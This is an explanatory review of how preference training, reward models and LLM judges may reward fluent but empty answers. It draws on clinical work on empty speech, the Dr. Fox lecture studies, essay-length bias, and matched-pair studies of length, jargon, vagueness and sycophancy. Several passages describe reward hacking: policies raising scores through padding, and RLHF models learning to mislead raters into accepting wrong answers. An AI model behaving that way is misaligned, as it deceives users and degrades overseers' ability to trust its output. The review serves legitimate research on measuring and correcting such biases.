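# Measuring substance in language-model answers: idea density, discourse coherence and the reward for fluent padding

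## What fluent but empty text is, and how training could reward it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rarely write a clumsy sentence, but their answers can still lack substance. *Fluent vacuity* is text that is grammatical and easy to read but gives the reader little specific, new or relevant information. People wrote such text long before computers did, but it matters in language models because developers train and rank them partly on judgements, by people or by other models, of which of two answers is better. Judges who are too easily impressed by smooth prose would unintentionally push the models towards fluent vacuity.

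Spotting empty prose takes time and careful reading, so an automatic measure would be useful. Psycholinguistics, the study of how people produce and understand language, offers two kinds of measure. *Idea density* is the number of ideas in a text divided by its number of words, an approach that dates back to reading experiments in the 1970s. Measures of *coherence* estimate how well the parts of a text fit into an understandable whole. Researchers developed these tools to study readers, ageing and disordered speech rather than chatbots.

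### Kinds of emptiness

Two invented sentences show the contrast. Either could turn up in an answer to someone who wants to spend less on heating.

> Empty: "Fuel costs are shaped by many different and closely connected factors, and carefully considering them is often deeply important."
>
> Substantive: "Loft insulation cut the house's gas bill by 210 pounds a year."

The empty sentence has 19 words and no mistakes. It would be just as true with "exam results" or "house prices" in place of "fuel costs", which suggests that it contains little information about fuel. The substantive sentence has 14 words and specifies an action, a bill, a sum and a period.

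Text can be empty in several ways, which don't always occur together. *Padding* is words that lengthen an answer without adding content, as with "closely", "carefully" and "deeply". *Vagueness* is the use of broad claims that fit many questions, as with "many different factors", instead of claims specific to the question asked. *Repetition* gives the reader the same content twice. *Irrelevance* is content that doesn't bear on the question, even if it is new and exact. The sentence about insulation would be irrelevant to someone who had asked about petrol, and repetitive in an answer that had already given the saving. Judging whether a sentence is empty can therefore require both the question and the rest of the answer, which is a problem for any measure that uses only the text of the answer.

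Padding and vagueness are easily confused, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of what preference models reward, treats them separately. Its vague sample answer about the benefits of exercise is only a dozen words long, with hardly any padding: exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". The specific version names visceral fat, inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The verbose sample is pompous and several times longer than the plain sentence it replaces, but it also adds jogging, a figure of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. A reader learns more from it than from the plain sentence, so length is a poor measure of padding even in an example meant to illustrate the fault.

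Being false is different from being empty. If the insulation had saved only 90 pounds, the substantive sentence would be wrong but just as specific, while the empty sentence can hardly be wrong because it claims so little. Everyday complaints about AI-generated text mix the two faults. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define "slop", a popular term for poor AI-generated text. Nine of them mentioned relevance, seven repetition, seven factual accuracy and five density, which Shaib and colleagues define as the amount of substantive content relative to the length of the text. Their scheme puts density and relevance under the usefulness of the information, and accuracy under its quality. It makes sense to keep accuracy and density separate, because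 a fact-check would pass the empty sentence and a density measure would not detect a wrong figure for the gas bill.

### The clinical precedent

Clinicians were describing fluent but empty speech decades before chatbots existed. McKenna and Oh (2005), in *Describing schizophrenic speech*, trace the idea to the psychiatrist John Wing. Around 1960, while interviewing people with schizophrenia, Wing met a patient whose way of talking was new to him. When asked how it was in hospital, the patient began to compare it with working and ended by saying that the job was "very much the same but, of course, it isn't exactly the same". All of the patient's conversation was like this. Wing considered it a variant of *poverty of speech*, the near-silence of some withdrawn patients, and gave both the same rating on his scale.

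In 1979, the American psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen distinguished poverty of speech, which means using fewer words, from *poverty of content*, which means conveying less information in just as many words (Cavieres, Alonso and colleagues, 2026, *Characterisation of alogia in people with schizophrenia using natural language processing*). Her scale covers 18 symptoms of disordered speech. *Schizophrenia and the structure of language* (Covington, He and colleagues, 2005) describes poverty of content as "wordy vagueness" and reports that it was among the four most common of these symptoms in her sample of 45 patients with schizophrenia.

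Hopkins Guides' *Thought Disorder*, which adapts its definitions from the scale, defines poverty of content as an adequate quantity of speech with prominent vagueness and the wrong level of abstraction. It uses separate terms for replies that miss the point of a question (tangentiality) and for excessive repetition (perseveration). Clinicians thus found reason to score vagueness, irrelevance and repetition separately in people, as one would want to in chatbot answers. The guide also notes that all these abnormalities are common in ordinary conversation, and that doctors are concerned with their frequency and severity.

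Andreasen (1979) wrote the definitions in *Thought, Language, and Communication Disorders* to describe behaviour without making inferences about the thinking behind it. This makes them easier to apply in other settings, because a reader can judge whether a transcript fits the description of poverty of content without taking a view on what produced it.

Research on dementia and stroke offers a second precedent, called *empty speech*. In *Empty speech in Alzheimer's disease and fluent aphasia*, Nicholas, Obler and colleagues (1985) asked four groups to describe a picture and applied 14 measures of emptiness to what they said. The groups were people with Alzheimer's disease, people with Wernicke's aphasia (fluent but often unintelligible speech after brain damage), people with anomic aphasia (trouble finding words) and healthy controls. The Alzheimer's patients produced more empty phrases and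 conjunctions than the Wernicke's patients, who made more errors that a listener notices at once, such as invented words and wrong sounds. In many respects the Alzheimer's patients resembled the people with anomic aphasia. But scores on naming tests did not correlate with empty speech, which suggests that trouble finding the right noun does not fully explain it.

Grammar survives comparatively well in Alzheimer's disease. *Language Disintegration in Dementia*, which compared types of dementia, found that vocabulary was more damaged than syntax and that patients with Alzheimer-type dementia used more empty words and pronouns as the disease advanced. Sirts, Piguet and Johnson (2017), in *Idea density for predicting Alzheimer's disease from transcribed speech*, describe patients' language as generally fluent and grammatical, with repetition and other empty speech filling gaps left by failing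 memory. It is less certain that patients also talk as much as healthy people. Nicholas and colleagues found about the same number of words in both groups, but *Analysis of word number and content in discourse of patients* found fewer words from people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. It suggests that differences in schooling and in how severity was graded may explain the conflict.

Speech can be fluent without being informative, and the reverse, so substance needs its own measure. Ding and Mirman (2025), in *Data-driven classification of narrative speech characteristics in stroke aphasia*, measured both qualities in 76 stroke patients. They scored speech rate and sentence structure, and separately counted words that were intelligible, accurate, relevant and informative, leaving out repeated ideas, filler and vague words such as "things". Their analysis produced two dimensions,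 fluency and informativeness. The method forces such dimensions to be uncorrelated, so the individual patients are better evidence that the two can differ. Eleven patients were fluent but uninformative, and 20 were informative but not fluent. The second group got the content across in few words, mostly isolated nouns and verbs in the example the paper prints.

Clinical research provides careful descriptions of empty language and some instruments for measuring it, but illness can't explain empty text from a language model. Where such text occurs, one possible cause is the way developers train the model.

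### Preference training

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then commonly adjust it with *preference training*, which in its standard form goes as follows.

The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same question. A rater reads both and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. The link between scores and choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, which Bharadwaj and colleagues set out in these terms:

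P(A preferred) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point for A gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters, so a score has no meaning on its own and does not measure how much substance an answer has. In the last step, the developers train the original model, now called the *policy*, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

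Training could come to reward polish because raters prefer it. Suppose that raters, given two answers with the same content, pick the smoother one 60 per cent of the time (an invented figure). The reward model that best fits these choices scores the smoother answer higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41 points. The preference is mild, and many raters wouldn't notice it in themselves. But the policy is trained to raise its score, not to reproduce the 60/40 split, so it can gain the 0.41 points on every answer by writing more smoothly. Polish is also easier to add than substance, because a graceful opening sentence can go in front of any answer, while a new fact has to be correct and relevant.

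Something similar can happen even if raters don't care about polish, because their choices record which answer won but not why. If thorough answers tend to win and also tend to be long, a reward model can fit much of the data by rewarding length. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this as one origin of the preference for long answers. They also suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to falsify. If so, careful raters contribute to the problem, since checking for errors can catch the sentence about the 210 pounds, if it is wrong, but never the one about closely connected factors. Both explanations of the data are conjectures. It is better established that reward models trained on such data favour vagueness, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that they chose vague answers much more often than humans did.

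*Reward hacking* usually means that a policy raises its score through features that no longer match what people wanted. A bias toward padding can also do harm without any training. Developers often compare two systems using an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score or compare answers, and combine its judgments into win rates. If the judge scores padded answers too highly, it distorts the ranking, and developers who use that ranking to pick their next model select for padding.

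### What a measure of substance has to pass

An automatic measure of substance might correct for such preferences, as a check on finished answers or as part of the reward. Whether it can depends on three separate questions, and a good result on one does not answer the other two.

*Reliability* is whether a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. A fixed program run twice on one text should give the same result, though two programs designed to count ideas may well disagree. Human readers also disagree. When three professional copy-editors marked the same 55 texts for Shaib and colleagues, their agreement on whether a text had a density problem was 0.55 on one chance-corrected statistic and 0.17 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On whether a text was slop at all, the second statistic was close to zero for every pair of editors.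 This disagreement makes it harder to check a program against expert opinion.

*Construct validity* is whether a measure captures the quality it is meant to capture. A program can give perfectly repeatable results and still lack it. Rezaii, Walker and Wolff (2019), in *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis*, had 30 people rate the density of meaning in 72 spoken sentences and compared the ratings with the output of a standard idea-density program. The correlation was −0.20, which is weak enough to be chance, but a valid measure of what those raters had in mind should have correlated clearly positively with their ratings. A different measure that Rezaii and colleagues built reached 0.42. Measures with the same name can also capture different things. Voppel, Ciampelli and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of conceptual overlap among formal thought disorder rating scales in psychosis*,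 compared 103 items from seven clinical scales and point out that "poverty of thought" refers to the quantity of speech on one scale, the patient's own experience on another and the ability to keep up a conversation on a third.

*Robustness to optimisation* is whether a measure still tracks substance when a writer is trying to raise the score. Evidence from ordinary text can't establish this, because its writers weren't trying to score well. For example, one of the best-known findings on idea density links young nuns' essays to Alzheimer's disease in old age, but the nuns wrote those essays decades before anyone counted the ideas in them. Training, by contrast, changes a policy in whatever direction raises the score. The standard idea-density program, as Sirts and colleagues describe it, first counts every verb, adjective, adverb, preposition and coordinating conjunction as an idea, then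 applies corrections. It therefore initially counts "closely", "carefully" and "deeply" as ideas, and rewarding density could train a policy to use more of them.

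## Whether human raters prefer fluent, empty answers

Raters' choices alone can't show whether they prefer fluent but empty answers, because someone who picks the longer of two answers may like the extra words or the extra facts. Long before chatbots, psychologists studying lecturers avoided this problem by deciding in advance how much content the audience would hear.

### Lectures with little in them

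In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to give a nonsensical lecture on game theory and the education of physicians. They introduced him as "Dr. Fox", an expert in the field, and coached him to mix double talk, invented words and contradictions with jokes and a warm manner. According to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, a forum post about the surviving film, the three audiences totalled 55 people, most of them educators or mental health professionals. They rated the lecture very favourably. *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014) reports that nine of them said they had read Dr. Fox's publications.

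This famous result is weak evidence because there was no second lecture to compare with the first, and nobody tested the listeners or asked them whether they had learned anything. Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, ran a proper experiment with the same actor. He recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, an expressive and a flat version at each of three levels of content: 26, 14 or 4 substantive points. Where they removed points, they added padding in the form of unrelated stories, announcements of what the lecture would cover and circular discussion. They randomly assigned each of 207 students to one lecture, then collected ratings and gave a 26-question test.

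| Delivery | Points covered | Mean rating | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was expressive, cutting the content from 26 points to 4 lowered the mean rating by about 4, or 0.3 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. When the delivery was flat, the same cut lowered it by about 14, or roughly one standard deviation. Expressive delivery seems to have made the students less sensitive to missing content.

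People often cite the comparison between the expressive lecture with 4 points and the flat one with 26, whose ratings did not differ significantly. But the two groups also had identical test scores, at 9.5, so by that measure they learned about equally much. The test was a poor measure of learning, though, because the expressive lecture covered only 4 of its 26 questions, and most of that group's 9.5 must have come from guessing or prior knowledge. Ware and Williams also couldn't tell whether the expressive lectures taught more or just made students try harder on the test.

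In later versions of the experiment, researchers told some students about the test beforehand and offered them a reward for correct answers. When Herbert Marsh and Ware reanalysed the data in 1982, they found that for these students, expressiveness raised only the ratings of enthusiasm, while content raised the ratings of the lecturer's knowledge and organisation. A meta-analysis by Abrami, Leventhal and Perry in the same year still found that expressiveness affected overall ratings much more than content did. So students could notice thin content when they had a motive and a specific question to answer, but their overall ratings mostly didn't reflect it. Preference data for language models also usually consist of overall judgements.

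FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists one replication of the original study, with a mixed outcome. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed students the 1970s film and gave them the original questionnaire. Every sample again rated the lecture favourably, even when Peer and Babad dropped the flattering introduction, reversed the wording of the questions or warned students about the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. Peer and Babad then asked the students whether they had learned anything, which the 1973 study had not done, and almost all said no. The students had enjoyed the lecture and knew that it was empty, but the original questionnaire gave them no way to say that it was empty.

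### Nonsense that sounds deep

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) tested written sentences, which, like a chatbot's answers, lack a lecturer's face and voice. They took ten statements from websites that arrange fashionable words at random into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In the first study, 279 students rated how profound each statement was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and 27 per cent of the students gave an average rating above 3.

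In a later study in the same paper, 114 online participants gave a set of random statements and vague real tweets an average rating of 2.72. They gave motivational quotations an average of 3.05 and plain truths, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention", 1.44.

People were rating depth, so their scores don't establish a preference for fluent, empty statements. A remark about babies may not seem deep, but it is more useful to a new parent than one about wholeness. The scale was also generous, since four of its five options described a statement as at least somewhat profound, and the instructions asked people to think about what each statement might mean. Empty chatbot prose is also rarely mystical. The sentence about fuel costs and their "closely connected factors" is a platitude, closer to the plain truths that people rated lowest. The experiment shows that people can find meaning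 in meaningless sentences when asked to look for it, but they never had to choose between a meaningless answer and an informative one.

Differences between raters may matter more for preference data. Students with better vocabularies gave the nonsense lower ratings (a correlation of −0.37), as did those who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer (−0.33). *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems* (Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues) pooled 46 experiments on who is receptive to such statements. *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025) reports that these experiments covered more than 13,600 people and that the pattern was broadly consistent. People who rated the nonsense highly also tended to find motivational quotations deeper, so the scale partly measures generosity towards statements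 of every kind. If receptivity carries over to chatbot answers, which these experiments did not test, the choice of raters would affect how highly a reward model scores vague answers.

### Long essays and high marks

Essay marking is closer to rating chatbot answers, because markers judge whole texts written in response to a question. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) uses data that include 1,783 essays in which 13- and 14-year-olds argued about the usefulness of computers. Essay length correlated at 0.74 with one marker's score and 0.75 with the other's, while the two markers' scores correlated with each other at 0.72. Word count therefore predicted a marker's score as well as the other marker's score did. In a set of 1,569 stories about patience, the correlations with length were lower, at 0.62 and 0.63.

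These figures are typical. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and score, and an analysis of the American SAT essay in which the number of words explained 39 per cent of the variation in scores. Training doesn't seem to remove the link, since in two older studies the paper describes, length correlated slightly more strongly with the scores of experienced markers than with those of novices.

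Kundu and Barbosa take the view that better writers get more done in the time allowed, so their essays are both longer and better. A study of primary schools that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite offers some support for this. Essay length correlated at 0.62 with ratings of overall quality, and equally with ratings of meaning and purpose, but at only 0.09 with ratings of grammar and spelling. This pattern is easier to explain if the longer essays said more than if their length merely impressed the markers, which we would expect to raise every rating.

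Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. In one study, length predicted professional markers' scores even after accounting for students' proficiency in English. This suggests bias, although students with equally good English can differ in how much they have to say. In the other study, 84 trainee teachers marked essays chosen so that length was unrelated to the professional score. With quality fixed, a bias towards length should have produced higher marks for the longer essays. Instead, the trainees gave length less credit than the professionals had.

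The experiment can show that the two groups weigh length differently, but not which group is biased, because it used the professionals' scores as its measure of quality. The trainees may have been at fault, since they had no training with the marking scheme. But if the professionals had over-rewarded length, a long essay with a middling score would have been worse than a short essay with the same score, and the trainees would have been right to mark it down.

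The charitable view also depends on conditions that don't hold for language models. Length is a fair sign of ability when a pupil has half an hour to write, because every extra sentence takes effort. But a model can write 800 words about as easily as 200. Markers who have learned from pupils that longer answers are better could apply that rule to models, where it no longer works.

### Choosing between model answers

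People who rate chatbot answers also judge well in some ways and are misled in others. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers, people recruited online for small paid tasks, judge the output of several models that are now old. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked whether each answer contained particular errors, including repetition, irrelevance and factual mistakes. To check that the crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same models had written to a different request. These answers were as fluent as the rest, but the crowdworkers rated them below the answer they were paired with more than 97 per cent of the time, which suggests that people notice irrelevance at least when it is this obvious.

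Refusals to answer, which anyone can see at a glance, lowered the overall scores most. Subtler faults, such as factual errors and misreadings of the request, lowered them much less. Agreement among the crowdworkers followed the same order, from 0.94 for refusals down to 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write more or less assertively, and in simpler or more complex language. Across the answers, perceived assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, and perceived complexity at 0.53. To estimate the true error rates, Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, though they admit that they were not a strictly unbiased standard. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive.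 They also wrongly judged the more assertive and more complex answers to be less repetitive. This is the finding most relevant to fluent, empty answers, because a confident or learned tone helped to hide the repetition.

The correlation of 0.68 is weaker evidence that raters prefer empty answers than it looks, because the hidden instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Models told to sound unsure refused to answer 24 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent normally, and their answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model told to sound unsure said it didn't know and outlined how to make ordinary gin. When told to sound assertive, it gave quantities and steps for sloe gin, so a rater who prefers that answer is choosing substance. A preference for assertiveness can therefore work against vagueness, since assertive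 answers make definite claims, although assertiveness also makes mistakes easier to accept.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a widely used set of training data. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, human raters had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, close to an even split. The answers also differed in many other ways, so raters may have chosen some of the lists because they contained more or better advice.

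Public voting sites supply such comparisons in bulk. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they like better. The site's operators wanted to know how far style was driving the rankings, so in 2024 they added the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model that turns votes into scores:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + effect of the style differences)

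Length had a much larger effect than headings, lists or bold type, and several models changed places once the operators adjusted for it. The adjustment makes it harder for a model to climb the ranking by writing longer answers. It can't show why voters liked the long answers, because the length term absorbs everything that tends to come with length, including useful detail. It therefore lowers the scores of models that won votes with thorough answers as well as those that won votes with padding.

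### Telling a taste for length from a taste for emptiness

Suppose that raters choose a 300-word answer over a 150-word one 70 per cent of the time (an invented figure). To find out why, an experimenter could pad the short answer to 300 words without adding facts, then ask raters to choose between the original and the padded version. If 70 per cent still choose the longer text, they like length for its own sake. If the split is even, they are indifferent to padding, and the first result came from the extra content. If only 30 per cent choose the longer text, they dislike padding and had put up with it to get the facts.

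Matched rewrites of this kind are the most direct test. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran one with human raters and found little sign that people prefer empty answers. Across length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the added feature had a slightly negative average correlation with people's choices (−0.12). They used only 100 pairs for each feature, and an average over five features can hide a preference for one of them. Changing only the style of an answer is also hard, and their own verbose sample added material about jogging and cortisol. Still, people who reliably chose a structured answer in ordinary data did not, on average, favour these features once the rewriting had removed most of the other differences.

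Expert raters can help in another way, because they can recognise when a paragraph contains nothing that a competent person didn't already know. But expertise in the subject is different from practice at rating, and the experienced essay markers relied on length slightly more than novices did. Experts also don't share a fixed standard. The copy-editors in the study of AI "slop" often disagreed about which texts were too thin. The benefit of using experts is most visible when there is something to check, such as the factual errors that the crowdworkers missed in assertive answers.

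Raters also tend to judge by tone when they are hurried or have little motive to check claims, because judging tone takes almost no effort. Students in the lecture experiments paid more attention to content once they expected a test on it. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave raters only a few minutes per item. After training on human feedback, the models were no better at answering questions about long passages or at programming, but raters accepted their wrong answers more often. In an earlier comparison between ChatGPT and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, which Hosking and colleagues summarise, people usually preferred the human answers. They still preferred ChatGPT's answers 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, and the investigators attributed this to its chatty, wordy style.

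Both of those studies concern wrong answers, which can still be full of specific claims. They show that people under time pressure can mistake persuasive writing for correct writing, so it is plausible that they would also mistake it for informative writing, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Raters do favour length, lists and an assured tone in ordinary comparisons, where these often accompany real content, but no experiment covered here shows them choosing an emptier answer over a fuller one because it is emptier. The lecture studies suggest a milder fault, which is that people asked for an overall verdict may fail to mark down missing content that they would report if asked about it. A reward model trained on those verdicts would then get no signal that the content was missing.

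## Whether reward models and LLM judges prefer padding and vagueness

People asked for an overall verdict may overlook missing content, but they showed little preference for padding when two versions of an answer differed in almost nothing else. Models trained on people's verdicts could behave differently, because the answers in their training data differ in length, layout and substance all at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same matched pairs to people, reward models and LLM judges, so the three can be compared directly.

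### Building the matched pairs

The study covers five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user or flattering them) and vagueness. For length, structure and jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language processing, because such questions need precise answers. People wrote 78 of these.

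It would be misleading to compare an original answer with a padded rewrite, because a model that rewrites a text also changes things it was not supposed to touch. The study therefore uses a double rewrite:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answers the question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer while changing nothing else.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the result to take the feature out again.

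The matched pair consists of the texts from steps 2 and 3. GPT-4o rewrote both, so any changes it makes every time should appear in both and cancel out.

Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature. They could choose either version or call a tie, and the majority decided. Paid online workers judged four of the features, but Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge. The researchers then ran the same pairs through four reward models and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork, so their results are not independent.

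### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues use two measures. For N pairs, where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false:

skew = (1/N) × sum of [model prefers the version with the feature]

miscalibration = (1/N) × sum of [model and human majority prefer different versions]

A reward model "prefers" whichever version gets the higher score, however small the lead.

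In an invented example with ten pairs, people prefer the padded version in pairs 1 to 3 and a model prefers it in pairs 1 to 6. The human skew is 0.3 and the model's is 0.6. The model and people disagree on pairs 4, 5 and 6, so miscalibration is 0.3. If the model had instead preferred the padded version in pairs 5 to 10, its skew would still be 0.6, but it would disagree with people on nine of the ten pairs. People may like the feature just as much as the model does, so a high skew is not a fault in itself.

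Miscalibration can't be expected to reach zero, because people also disagree with each other. For the length pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9 per cent, on a scale that gives full credit when all three raters agree and two-thirds when only two do. This means all three agreed on only about one pair in six. Since most majorities were two to one, even a very good model would often disagree with them. The skews for length are more trustworthy, because they depend on the overall balance of choices and not on the verdict for each pair.

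### What the models chose

The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 per cent. Only 89 length pairs produced a clear human majority, so the human figure could be off by about 10 points in either direction, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. For jargon, the skew was 47.5 per cent for the reward models and 20.9 per cent for people. The reward models preferred the vague version in about 61 per cent of pairs.

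Miscalibration averaged 39.4 per cent over the five features and exceeded 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness. Two raters choosing independently, one picking jargon 47.5 per cent of the time and the other 20.9 per cent, would disagree less often, on about 48 per cent of pairs, so the reward models' choices about jargon did not help predict people's choices.

Structure had the highest skew, at 89.5 per cent, but it is the least worrying result because people chose the structured version just as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6 per cent. The average correlation between the features and people's choices was slightly negative (−0.12), despite people's strong liking for lists. For a strong reward model's choices, the average was clearly positive (+0.36).

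The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50 per cent. The reward models' rate was close to people's.

The result for vagueness is harder to interpret than the result for length. The vague answers came from prompting GPT-4o for an overview that covered a wider range of aspects without much detail. In the paper's example, the vague answer has eight headings, from objectives to future prospects, while the specific answer is continuous prose. Models that choose structured answers nine times out of ten may have preferred the vague answers for their headings or wider coverage. The human judges of these pairs also ran the study and knew what a vague rewrite looked like. All the questions came from one research field, so the result may not hold for everyday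 advice.

The length pairs have a different weakness, because GPT-4o can't change only a text's length. The short versions may have lost some content, and a model that chose the long version may have chosen it for that content. But people preferred the short version about two to one, so they apparently didn't miss anything it had lost. The instruction printed in the appendix for removing structure is instead an instruction to remove flattery. This may be a copying error, but if it isn't, the structure pairs are not what the paper describes.

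### Why a model would go further than its raters

Part of the exaggeration comes from how skew is defined. In the training data, people favoured jargon only slightly, at 54.4 per cent. A reward model that learned exactly this tendency would give jargon a lead of 0.18 points. If two answers differed only in jargon, the one with jargon would win every time, so a 54 per cent tendency in people would become a 100 per cent skew in the model. Skew measures how consistently a model favours a feature, but not how strongly, and the strength matters once a policy trains on the scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training on human feedback, argues that optimisation can amplify a bias already in the reward but can't create one.

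The actual reward models' skew towards jargon was 47.5 per cent, a little below the 54.4 per cent in their training data but far above the 20.9 per cent among people who judged matched pairs. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with expertise and people accept it, but they reject it when someone adds it for no reason. The reward models seem not to have learned this distinction, probably because few pairs in the training data illustrated it.

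Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same preference comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the ambiguity. According to an analysis cited in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), models rely on irrelevant features because the preference data favour those features on average and because the features correlate with real quality. This correlation can mislead a model even if every rater is careful. According to the same analysis, training on ties, pairs in which neither answer should win, reduces the reliance.

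When two rules fit the data about equally well, a model may learn the easier one. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes how reward models trained in the standard way can use verbosity, tone and sycophancy as shortcuts to reduce their error. Length is especially easy to use, because a model can detect it without understanding the answer. In *One Bias After Another*, for example, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model that did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones on school mathematics problems, but often chose the right answer when that answer was padded.

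Imbalance in the training data is a less convincing explanation for reward models' preference for length and vagueness than for their preference for structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the correlation between these two features and human choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, and that people tended to prefer the shorter version in the rewritten length pairs. If the raters behind the training data did not clearly prefer long answers, the reward models' preference for them must have another source. One possible source is the language models that reward models are built from, but the study didn't test this.

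LLM judges may also favour vague answers because they are hard to fault. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) offers some support for this. It used an LLM judge to compare answers to questions about statutes with an official reference. The judge often passed generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the ministry responsible, while human evaluators marked them down. It also wrongly penalised answers that gave more specific detail than a short reference did. One would expect both mistakes from a judge that checks for conflicts with the reference rather than for information, because a generic answer conflicts with very little. These mistakes were exceptions, though, since the judge agreed with the human evaluators on 88.3 per cent of answers.

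### Training the preference away

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models with new training pairs. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the original verdict, so that the answer with the feature always lost. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary examples.

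Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The averages conceal large differences between features (all figures in percentage points):

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
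|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The repair clearly improved the models' judgments only on vagueness and jargon. For length, the repaired models chose the longer version less often, but they agreed with people on individual pairs hardly more than before. They were no better at identifying when length was justified, although disagreement among the raters would have made such an improvement hard to detect. For structure, the repair pushed the models away from something people like, which may have reduced agreement.

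Even the gain for vagueness may be limited to GPT-4o's way of being vague, because GPT-4o made both the training pairs and the test pairs, using the same instructions. A test on vague answers by people or another model would show whether the reward models had learned anything more general. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the repaired reward models, so nobody knows whether such a policy would write less padding or find another way to raise its score.

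### Newer reward models

More recent reward models are less easily swayed. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of answers that people had already judged. A Gemini model removed a feature, such as length, from the better answer and added it to the worse one. A stronger Gemini model discarded any pair in which this seemed to have reversed which answer was better. Zhou and colleagues then measured what share of a model's correct verdicts became wrong. For length, the share was 22.2 per cent for one of the Skywork reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, and 12.5 and 15.5 per cent for two successors trained on larger and better-filtered data.

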